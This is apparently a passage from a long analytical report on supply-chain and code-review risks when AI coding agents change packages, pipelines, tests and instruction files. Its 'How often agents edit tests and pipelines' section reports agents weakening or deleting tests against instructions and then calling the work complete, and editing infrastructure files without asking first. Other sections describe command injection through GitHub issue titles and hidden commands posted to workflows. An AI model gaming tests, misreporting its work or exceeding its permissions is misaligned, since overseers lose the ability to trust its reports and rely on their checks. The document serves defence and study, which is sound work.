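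PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and the second about eight minutes after its upload. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates from average download rates that people may have downloaded them about 150 times. A routine build while either malicious version was available could have installed it without any pull request, even for a team that had reviewed and approved agent-framework months earlier, if the team's manifest allowed a range of versions and it had no lockfile.

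Other attacks do use install scripts. In October 2026, an attacker added one to the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that this isolation gave no protection, because developers install the package on their own machines and build servers, where the script may be able to reach passwords and tokens. npm 12 would block such a script by default. Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026) reports that a worm that spread through npm and PyPI a few weeks earlier waited for a program to run normally, so npm 12 would not block it.

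None of these attacks depended on a coding agent, and a person who installed the same version would have been equally exposed. Least privilege helps during the agent's session, because a malicious package can steal little from a machine that stores no secrets. It does not give that protection once the package runs in the shop's service.

### What the defences stop

A lockfile prevents a package from changing between review and deployment if the build installs exactly what the lockfile lists. A team that had locked agent-framework at version 1.26.0 would not have received the malicious releases until someone updated the lockfile. But if the agent picked a vulnerable version or a slopsquatted package, the lockfile causes every later build to install it.

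Advisory checks compare a project's packages with public lists of known vulnerabilities and malware. Singla and colleagues found that all 924 of the agents' vulnerable choices were already in the database when the pull requests opened, so an advisory check could have flagged every one and, in most cases, named a safe version. These checks cannot detect a malicious release until somebody has found and reported it.

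A waiting period gives people time to find malicious code in a new release before a project adopts it. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has by default waited until a release is three days old before opening a pull request (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies the wait by pointing to attacks that were caught quickly. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages, which together were downloaded more than two billion times a week. Developers noticed within about two hours, and npm removed the malicious versions. A review of 21 well-known attacks found that several others also lasted only hours.

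Before the default changed, few projects had set a waiting period for dependency updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had set one by the end of April 2026, most often seven days.

The evidence for short waits comes from attacks that were caught, and those caught quickly tend to involve popular packages. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. Another group hid its code so that it unlocked only inside a real project, and split it between pairs of packages so that neither looked complete. That campaign began in September 2026, and its latest packages were still on PyPI on 2 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating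 PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers*. Waiting three or even seven days would have made little difference to either campaign.

Dependabot's wait also applies only to pull requests that Dependabot opens. When a coding agent installs a package itself, any delay has to come from the package manager. The blogger Stéphane Robert notes that since April 2026, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has refused versions less than 24 hours old, while npm has a similar setting that is off by default. A team using npm could therefore have a three-day wait for routine updates and none for packages its agent adds.

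An approved-package list is the strictest of these defences. In Help Net Security's report on agent-framework, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises firms to install packages from an internal mirror, a private copy of the registry that contains only approved versions. An agent limited to such a mirror could not install a package with an invented name, and it could install a new malicious release only if someone had approved that version. Approving packages by name alone would not be enough, because agent-framework was a legitimate package. The firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent allows access to the public registries by default, so a team with a mirror would also have to block them.

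If the agent can only use package versions on an approved list, someone has to examine each version, and the agent has to stop when it needs one that nobody has approved. The list adds little protection if the examiner approves whatever the agent requests. Even if a careful examiner had tested, on its own, one of the packages with the hidden code, it would have worked as advertised.

### Taking the newest version or waiting

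YUL directs agents to the newest release, which conflicts with a waiting period before adopting new releases. During the agent-framework attack, while the malicious version 1.26.1 was the newest on PyPI, YUL would have stopped an agent from pinning the clean version, 1.26.0, and required it to use 1.26.1. A three-day wait would have kept the agent on 1.26.0.

A project that waits before adopting new releases can spend that time running a version whose flaws are already public, an objection that Sharma and colleagues raise. Dependabot avoids much of this problem by opening security updates immediately. The npm 12 changelog lists a setting that exempts chosen packages from the waiting period and a warning for when the period blocks a security fix.

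A tool like YUL could combine the two rules by requiring the newest release that is at least three days old and has no known vulnerabilities, but skipping the wait when a newer release fixes a known vulnerability in the version the project uses. The exception would depend on timely advisories. If a package's developers release a fix on Monday and announce the vulnerability the following week, the tool would treat the fix as an ordinary update and hold it back for three days. Because security fixes would skip the wait, they would reach the project with the least outside scrutiny, so a team with time to read the code of only a few updates should probably read those.

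## Changes to build pipelines, infrastructure and permission settings

A change to a project's configuration can do more lasting harm than a flaw in a single feature, because it alters how the team checks, builds or runs all later code. A flawed invoice export, for example, exposes invoices until somebody fixes it. Configuration changes can also loosen the limits on the agent itself. A team that starts its agent with the least privilege possible can approve a series of these changes and have much looser limits a few months later.

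### Small edits with lasting effects

A repository usually contains the pipeline's workflow definitions, along with settings for the tests and scanners. Many teams also keep infrastructure as code there. These files describe servers, networks and access rights, and a tool reads them to set up the real ones. One line in such a file can affect every later change:

| File | One-line edit | Effect after the merge |
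|---|---|---|
| Workflow definition | Continue when the tests fail | Later changes can merge with failing tests |
| Scanner settings | Skip the `exports` folder | The scanner stops reporting flaws in that folder |
| Container configuration | Run the program as administrator | An intruder who takes over the program controls its whole container |
| Cloud access rules | Replace "read invoices" with "all actions" | Every later version of the service can alter or delete invoices |
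| Agent instructions | Tell agents to fetch invoices with `find_invoice` | Later agents may repeat the missing ownership check |

An agent could make any of these edits while honestly trying to finish its task. For example, if the service fails with an "access denied" error, the agent could remove the error by adding a rule that allows everything.

The earlier formula for an agent's authority treated three sets as fixed: the agent's own permissions *P*, the changes *R* that reviewers and checks would accept, and the service's permissions *S*. In a real project, merging a change *c*<sub>*t*</sub> can alter all three:

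(*P*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *S*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) = *f*(*P*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>, *S*<sub>*t*</sub>, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Most changes leave the sets as they were. But if the scanner keeps raising false alarms about the `exports` folder, the agent might open a pull request that configures it to skip that folder. This change contains no vulnerability. If the agent then adds an SQL injection flaw to the folder a month later, the flaw passes every check that still applies. An audit of the agent's permissions would not reveal the problem, since *P* never changed.

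*P* can grow in the same way if the agent runs inside the pipeline, because a file in the repository then helps to set the agent's permissions. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched almost 197,000 active GitHub repositories and found 6,345 whose histories include workflows that use or configure coding agents. Such a workflow can limit who may start the agent and what the agent can do with its token, a temporary credential that GitHub issues for each run. Among workflows that start when someone posts an issue or a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% declare the token's permissions. The rest use the default for the repository or organisation. That default may be read-only, so the figure doesn't show that these agents have too much access. But an administrator who loosens the default gives every agent that relies on it more access without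 editing any workflow.

### Instruction files that agents read

Many projects keep a text file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that tells agents how to build the project and which conventions to follow. A survey cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 59% to 67% of these files had changed in more than one commit.

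An outdated or mistaken line in an agent's instruction file can spread into a lot of code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex CLI an outdated instruction file, which the agents followed in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

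Instruction files are much less reliable for forbidding actions. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a tool that turns written rules into checks outside the model achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. An instruction such as "never edit the workflows" therefore makes an agent less likely to edit them, but the agent is still able to.

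Reviewers may treat an instruction file as documentation because it is written in ordinary prose. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) suggests that these files are most comparable to infrastructure settings, which security researchers already check for dangerous patterns. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in the pipeline, instructions and settings hardly differ. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that the written instructions and the execution settings together define the workflow. Rewording a paragraph of the instructions can therefore change what the pipeline does.

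### Changes that edit their own tests

When someone opens a pull request, GitHub normally runs the workflow and the tests as the pull request would leave them. Let *k*, *t* and *p* be the project's current code, tests and pipeline, and *k*′, *t*′ and *p*′ the versions in the pull request. The result on the reviewer's screen is:

*V*(*k*′, *t*′, *p*′)

If the pull request edits only the code, the existing tests and pipeline run on it (*t*′ = *t* and *p*′ = *p*). If it also edits the tests and pipeline, a green check mark may mean only that the new code passes the checks as changed by the same pull request.

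Suppose the shop has a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and passes only if the request is refused. An agent reorganises the invoice lookup and leaves out the ownership check, so the test fails. The agent can make it pass by restoring the check or by changing the expected result from "refused" to "allowed". The pipeline reports success in both cases.

This mistake is easier to spot than the one in the original export, because the diff shows the edited expectation. But a changed test is not suspicious in itself, since somebody would have to update the test if the shop decided to let accountants see their clients' invoices. Only a person who knows what the shop decided can tell a mistaken edit from a legitimate one.

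Mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database, can make tests circular in a less visible way. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits to test files. If the agent writes a mock database that returns only the logged-in customer's invoices, the faulty export will pass a test for ownership, even though the real database would return any customer's invoices.

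### How often agents edit tests and pipelines

Users have complained that agents tamper with tests and infrastructure files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a report that Claude repeatedly deleted or weakened tests, against written instructions, and then described the features as complete. Another user's agent repeatedly edited infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules and a custom procedure requiring it to ask first. Such complaints can't show how common the behaviour is, because users rarely report sessions in which an agent left these files alone.

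The best evidence on how often agents modify or delete tests is more reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, dating from January 2025 to April 2026. It compared pull requests with traces of an agent to others in the same repository, adjusting for size. Those with agent traces had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests. Agents mostly added tests. When they modified existing ones, they were more likely than people to add assertions, the lines that check for the expected result.

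*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents deleted 2.6 times as many tests as they added in Java pull requests whose tests did not increase coverage of the agent's own code. One would expect to find deletions in that group. Neither study establishes how many of the edits weakened an important check.

Agents edit pipelines less often than application code. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that 2,383 of about 33,600 agent pull requests (7%) changed a pipeline file. Maintainers merged 67.8% of those and 71.8% of the rest. Across almost 100,000 pipeline runs, 75.6% succeeded when the pull request had changed the pipeline and 74.9% when it hadn't. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

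The figures suggest that agents rarely leave a pipeline unable to run. They are weaker evidence that the pipeline still checks what it used to, because removing a failing step also raises the success rate. Researchers could measure this by running both the old and new pipelines on the new code and counting how often their results differ.

### Who reviews infrastructure changes

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, October 2026) examined whether people review pull requests that change both application code and infrastructure. The study used 26,999 merged pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. Of these, 21,855 came from a newer version of AIDev and 5,144 from MOSAIC-3M, which has about equal numbers of pull requests by agents and by people.

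About 4.5% of agents' pull requests in each dataset touched both kinds of file. Most of the infrastructure edits were to pipelines, and more than half of the matched pull requests changed only one infrastructure file.

These pull requests tend to be larger than others, so a plain comparison would confuse the effect of infrastructure with that of size. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired each one with a pull request that touched application code but no infrastructure. The two had to be by the same agent, in the same group of programming languages and in a similar part of the project, and either both or neither had to include tests. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the one with the closest number of application files, provided that:

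|*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*j*</sub>| ≤ 0.28

Here *z* is the logarithm of the number of application files, measured in standard deviations from the average. About a third of the pull requests had no match this close, and the researchers dropped them, which left 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M. They matched people's pull requests in the same way. They then counted how many had merged with no comment or review from any person other than the author:

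| Authors and dataset | Pairs | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' infrastructure changes merged without outside review, half of them within about half an hour. Changes that touched infrastructure were slightly more likely to be reviewed in AIDev but less likely in MOSAIC-3M, though the MOSAIC-3M result rests on 80 pairs and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). In both datasets, a large share of agents' ordinary changes also merged without outside review.

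Maintainers often merge their own work without review, and many of them use agents, which could explain why agents' pull requests are reviewed less often. To rule this out, Soualhi and Suleiman separately analyzed 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from contributors with no formal role in the project. Outside reviewers looked at 82.7% of those by people and 63.6% of those by agents. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests.

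That number can make the difference seem larger than it is because it compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The share of pull requests that got a review was 63.6% for agents and 82.7% for people, a difference of 19 percentage points. The odds of review were about 1.75 for agents (0.636/0.364) and 4.8 for people (0.827/0.173), so they were roughly 63% lower for agents even before any adjustment.

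The 2,232 pull requests also included all kinds of changes, so they don't show that agents' infrastructure changes in particular escape review. Outsiders may not have initiated all of them, either. Copilot's cloud agent opens pull requests under its own name, but only people with write access can start it. If the study counted such accounts as contributors with no formal role, maintainers requested some of these pull requests and may have read them before merging.

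The data have other weaknesses. All the pull requests date from June and July 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current agents behave or how teams have adapted since. File records were missing for 18.7% of the AIDev pull requests from that period, and almost all of those were by Claude Code, which was missing 94.5% of its records. The study includes only merged pull requests, so it misses every dangerous edit that a reviewer rejected. The researchers describe their results as causal, but matching can account only for what they measured, and they had no record of how risky each change was or what people discussed in private. They also classified files mainly by name and location, so they couldn't distinguish an edit that removes a test from one that updates a version number.

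Soualhi and Suleiman argue that when a pull request edits the pipeline and nobody reviews it, a passing check provides "zero independent assurance". This is true if the edit removes or weakens the check, but if the edit only adds a step that publishes documentation, the existing tests still check the code.

### The Snowflake workflow

In June 2026, a workflow edit exposed internal data at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other firms. Whenever somebody opened an issue in one of Snowflake's public repositories, a workflow used an access token to create a matching ticket in Jira, where Snowflake tracks its work.

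The original workflow put the issue's title in an environment variable, a named value that the command shell treats as data. A pull request merged on 18 June changed the workflow so that GitHub pasted the title into a shell script. According to Wiz (2026), the security company that found the flaw, the script had a step to neutralise special characters in the title, but it ran only after the title had become part of the script. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore open an issue whose title contained a command, and the workflow would run it.

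Another line appeared to restrict who could trigger the workflow. It compared the pull request author's name with a particular bot's name, but a new issue has no pull request, so the condition was always true. A reviewer would have had to know what information GitHub supplies with each kind of event to notice this. GitHub's Advanced Security scanner checked the file but didn't flag the flaw.

Five days after the merge, Wiz's automated testing agent found the flaw and obtained the Jira token, which could read projects on engineering, security compliance and reported vulnerabilities. Snowflake restored the safe version that day and replaced the token the next day. The company says its logs show no access by anyone else. The logs are not public, as The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out, so the only accounts of the extent of the exposure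 come from Snowflake and Wiz. No release of Snowflake's software contained the workflow.

The Hacker News, a security news site, checked the original commits and found that GitHub's records attributed the unsafe lines to a Snowflake engineer, who had committed them on 25 August 2025, almost ten months before the merge. Copilot's commit had changed a different file. When Wiz published its findings in August 2026, it had blamed the flaw on Copilot Autofix, GitHub's tool for repairing vulnerabilities. Other outlets repeated this, including SC Media (2026), which reported that Copilot had co-authored the change. The evidence was a line in the merged commit that listed Copilot as a co-author. That line was there because Snowflake had squashed the pull request, which combines all its commits into one and keeps every contributor's name.

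Wiz corrected its article the same evening and added that it was unclear whether AI had helped with the change. Its chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told ITPro that Copilot had not created the vulnerable lines and that "just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough" (*Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*).

Wiz and GitHub still disagree about whether Copilot reviewed the change. Wiz says it did and found nothing wrong, while GitHub says Copilot Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to the vulnerable code. They may partly be talking about different products, since Luttwak was referring to the Advanced Security scan.

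The case shows how much authority a small edit can give away, though it is not evidence that agents write dangerous workflows. A stranger who only had permission to open an issue could use Snowflake's Jira token, much as Tymshare's customer could use the compiler's permission to overwrite the billing file.

Attackers look for this weakness too. According to *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026), which summarizes a report in The Register, someone posted at least 83 issues, comments and pull requests with hidden commands to 61 public repositories. Most of the posts appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but couldn't tell whether they had altered any code.

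### Required owners for sensitive files

GitHub lets a team assign owners to files and folders in a `CODEOWNERS` file and block any merge that changes those files until an owner approves. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend this for workflow and infrastructure folders, along with at least one approval from a person other than the author and no automatic merging. In their data, 9% to 10% of agents' pull requests changed infrastructure, either alone or alongside application code. The rule would therefore send about one in ten pull requests to an owner, which is much more manageable than having a specialist read them all.

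It is hard to list the right files. The shop's workflow runs `npm test`, but `package.json` defines what that command does, so an agent could edit `package.json` to skip half the tests without touching the workflow. If the team adds `package.json` to the list, owners will also have to approve every new package, and may start approving changes without reading them. The list should also include the instruction files and `CODEOWNERS` itself. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) proposes naming responsible reviewers inside the instruction file. People would then know whom to ask, but this doesn't stop a merge.

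A team that counts Copilot's review as an approval should probably not do so for paths that have code owners. Even a human owner may miss a flaw like Snowflake's if they don't know how GitHub handles issue titles.

### Pipelines and tests from outside the branch

A team can prevent a pull request from being checked by its own version of the pipeline by keeping the required workflow in a separate repository, or by running the version on the default branch. The check is then *V*(*k*′, *t*′, *p*). The tests still come from the pull request, so the team could also run the old ones, *V*(*k*′, *t*, *p*). In the shop example, the old test would fail because customers can now open one another's invoices.

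Tests have to change when the product does, so a failure of this kind can't block every merge, but it gives the reviewer a short list of behaviour to ask about. The original invoice export would not have caused such a failure, because no earlier test covered exports.

GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger runs the default branch's version of a workflow, but it can also give that workflow access to the repository's secrets, even when the pull request comes from a stranger. If the workflow then runs the stranger's code, that code may be able to steal the secrets. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agent workflows with this trigger, and only 55% restricted who could start them. The others may still be safe if they never run the submitted code or pass its text to an agent.

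### Read-only tokens

With a read-only default, a workflow that doesn't specify permissions can't use GitHub's token to push code or change settings. Any additional access has to be listed in the workflow file. A merged change can still widen a workflow's permissions, but the default makes the request visible in the diff, where an owner can question it.

The setting covers only the token that GitHub issues, so it would not have protected Snowflake, whose workflow exposed a Jira token. The workflow was meant to create tickets, so a Jira account that could create them but not read existing projects would have given an intruder much less access.

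## What tests, scanners and AI reviewers add to human approval

Tests, static scanners and AI reviewers can check every change, including those that no person reads. How much each adds to human review depends on which defects it catches that people miss.

### Tests

A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected. It can reveal errors that a diff doesn't show, such as a change to one file that breaks a feature in another. But it checks only behaviour that somebody thought to specify. The shop's test, for example, didn't check whether a user could export a stranger's invoice.

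Agents increasingly write the tests too. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that added or edited a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. For four of the five agents, maintainers merged pull requests with and without tests at similar rates, so adding tests doesn't seem to win approval by itself. The study did not assess how good the tests were. When one agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that never considered that a customer might request a stranger's invoice won't test whether the shop refuses the request.

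A few hundred tests can miss rare errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment from 1986. Agents wrote 69 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor, and 48 versions passed all 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 were checked against a reference program on a million random inputs, the average version gave a wrong answer 387 times. A program with that error rate has about a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests. To find such errors with fewer tests, someone has to guess where they are and write a test for that case.

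### Static scanners and GitHub's built-in checks

The simplest rules in a static scanner search the source code for text that looks like a password. More capable scanners, such as GitHub's CodeQL, can follow a value from, say, a web form to a database query and raise an alert if nothing makes it safe on the way. This helps find flaws like SQL injection, which look much the same in every program.

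The rule that customers may export only their own invoices is specific to the shop. A scanner might warn about an endpoint with no access check, but the invoice export does check that the user is logged in. A general scanner rule may not distinguish it from a legitimate page where the shop's accountants can open any invoice. The team could write its own scanner rule to flag any code that fetches invoices without the shared function, but somebody would first have to realise that agents might bypass it.

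GitHub has run several automated checks on its own coding agent's code since October 2025 (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities, secret scanning looks for passwords, API keys and access tokens, and Copilot code review adds a second review. GitHub also looks up each newly added package in its Advisory Database. According to GitHub, this last check covers malware and vulnerabilities rated High or Critical for severity, so an agent could add a package with a known Medium vulnerability without triggering it.

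The session log records what the checks found. The agent may fail to fix these problems, so a team that wants unresolved findings to block the merge should also make the scan a required check. Some projects may not run CodeQL at all, since GitHub suggests that teams may want to turn it off if it takes a long time.

In June 2026, GitHub extended the checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, when they work inside a GitHub repository. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) claims that the checks had by then prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities", but it doesn't give the number of changes scanned or flaws missed. Haque and colleagues counted about 2,100 pull requests by Copilot in July 2025 in popular repositories alone, so "hundreds" over eight months probably comes from a small share of Copilot's work. Either Copilot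 rarely writes these kinds of flaws or the checks miss many of them, as GitHub's scanner missed the flaw in Snowflake's workflow.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer receives the diff and the pull request's description, and it can often search the rest of the repository. It could therefore find the shop's shared invoice function, in a file that a busy colleague might never open, and detect that the export doesn't use it.

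*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of AI reviewers. It used 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge, and in the other half it was found only afterwards. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug. A review counted as successful if the bug was among its top five comments.

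The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9% of the bugs. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The 64.2% is the most encouraging result for a team considering adding an AI reviewer to its human ones.

The Linux kernel's developers have a similar tool, Sashiko, which reviews proposed changes in 11 stages, according to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. Separate stages check for problems with memory, locking and security, among other things, and a later one tries to remove false alarms. Sashiko's developers tested it on bugs from the last 1,000 kernel commits tagged as fixes. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of the bugs.

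All of those bugs had passed human review, and the developers suggest that Sashiko is in some sense already above human level. The comparison is unfair to human reviewers, who would score zero however good they were, because the sample excludes every bug they caught before the merge. The result suggests that an AI reviewer could have caught about half of the known bugs that maintainers let through, although the developers were testing their own tool.

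Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that review tools raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests from Python projects. The best system found about a third of the known bugs.

The use of older models explains much of the gap between the results of Pereira and colleagues and those of Yang and colleagues. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, though in different ways. It found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the post-merge bugs that Yang and colleagues collected. So the two benchmarks seem about equally hard when the bugs come from the same stage.

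Pereira and colleagues also found that helpful comments are a poor sign of how many bugs a tool catches. AI judges rated 78% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A developer could find its comments useful without learning how many bugs it missed.

AI reviewers share some weaknesses with human ones. Yang and colleagues found that they did worse on large diffs, and that their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. The reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but reported the bug in only 56.2%. Most of the reviewers' steps were reading and searching, and only about 8% ran code. AI reviewers can also be misled into accepting faulty code.

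The researchers repeated the test on 800 pull requests from two very large private repositories at one company, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Detecting the missing ownership check requires knowledge of the project, so a company should not expect the open-source detection rate for it.

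### False alarms

A reviewer that objected to every change would never miss a bug, so detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. False alarms are harder to measure because a comment that doesn't match the known bug may still be correct. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review in Yang and colleagues' test, but they did not try to measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many of the comments that didn't match the known bug were worth reading.

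Sashiko's developers put its false alarm rate at under 20%, based on limited manual checks, and describe most of the false alarms as borderline. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a test of smaller models on 50 real pull requests, for which people had listed 136 issues worth raising. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 56 of the issues and made 116 comments that matched none, about two-thirds of its total. The list may have been incomplete, and one of the researchers works for VibeOps, which makes an AI review tool.

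False alarms can be worse when a model must give a verdict rather than just comment. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested reviewers on short hardware designs and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change it tested. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise reports that models systematically misjudge correct code as failing its requirements.

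Since most changes are sound, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are defective, and an AI reviewer flags 14 of those along with 10% of the 980 sound ones. It then flags 112 changes, of which 98 are sound. Developers may well start to ignore the warnings if seven out of eight are false.

An AI reviewer's comments can also affect how people review. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers found more minor issues when they were given AI-written reviews, but the number of serious issues they found didn't increase, and they saved no time. A team that adds an AI reviewer therefore can't assume that its human reviewers will still catch what they caught before.

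### Whether models miss the same flaws

Contrary to most of this research, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection. It concedes, however, that if models of the same family write and review the code, the reviewer may miss the flaws that the writing model tends to produce. To address this, it recommends having a model that specialises in security approve the code. For defects unlike those in a model's training data, it recommends requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through. Requiring agreement would add false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly objected to 10% of sound changes, independently of one another, together they would block 27% of them.

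Models vary widely in how well they review their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise old code and then judge whether their version still behaved the same way. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 83 of them (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. A model's error rate when writing code did not predict how well it reviewed.

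Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't always help either. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave two models 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and returned a final program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
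|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 caught many of its own mistakes, but Claude caught more of them. In reviews of Claude's drafts, Claude repaired three and broke three, while GPT-5.5 repaired three and broke 13. Claude was both the stronger programmer and the better reviewer here, but the GPT-5.5 drafts it reviewed still ended up slightly worse than the programs it wrote alone. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage, because the author can reject a bad suggestion.

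*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more benefit from mixing models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the stronger of the other models, so the reviewers' ability, rather than the mixing, may explain the gain. The paper has one author and has not been peer reviewed, and Song could not verify some of the records.

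The test by Yang and colleagues deserves more weight because it used real bugs and newer models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs. Pooling three of its reviews raised this to about 61%, and pooling reviews by three different models gave about 60%. A single review by Opus 5 found more bugs than either pool. On this evidence, a team would do better to use one stronger reviewer than to combine several.

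Different models can also make the same mistake because they start from the same instructions. In the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues counted 429 inputs on which at least two of the 48 programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The shop's request to "let customers export their invoices" is also ambiguous because it doesn't explicitly exclude other people's invoices. An AI reviewer that compares the code with the request may find that they match.

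Redundancy still helped in that experiment. When the researchers combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

### How many defects get past several checks

The earlier formula for flawed changes, *N* × *p* × *m*, also applies to defects in general, with *p* as the share of changes that are defective and *m* as the probability that every check misses a given defect. Suppose there are two checks, a human reviewer who misses a share *h* of defects and a scanner that misses a share *s*. If their misses are independent, then *m* = *h* × *s*. If they are not, *m* can lie anywhere in this range:

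max(0, *h* + *s* − 1) ≤ *m* ≤ min(*h*, *s*)

In an example with invented numbers, a team merges 1,000 changes, of which 20 (2%) are defective. Its reviewers miss 12 of the defects (60%), and its scanner misses 10 (50%). If the misses are independent, the scanner catches six of the 12 defects that the reviewers missed, and the other six get past both.

At one extreme, the reviewers and the scanner never catch the same defect. The reviewers catch eight, the scanner catches ten others, and only two escape. At the other extreme, the reviewers miss everything the scanner misses, so ten defects escape and the scanner adds only two catches to the reviewers' eight.

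Now suppose the team doubles its output, and the reviewers, with more to read, miss 75% of the defects. The scanner is as good as before:

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective changes (2%) | 20 | 40 |
| Reviewers miss | 12 (60%) | 30 (75%) |
| Scanner misses | 10 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| Escape if the misses overlap as little as possible | 2 | 10 |
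| Escape if the misses are independent | 6 | 15 |
| Escape if the misses overlap as much as possible | 10 | 20 |

If misses are independent, output doubles but the number of escaped defects rises two and a half times, from six to 15. To bring it back to six, the scanner would have to miss 20% of defects instead of 50%.

Reviewers and scanners probably catch more of the same flaws than they would if their detections were independent. Scanners are best at finding flaws with a familiar pattern, such as SQL injection, and human reviewers also found these most easily in the experiments with planted vulnerabilities. A missing business rule is hard for both to detect.

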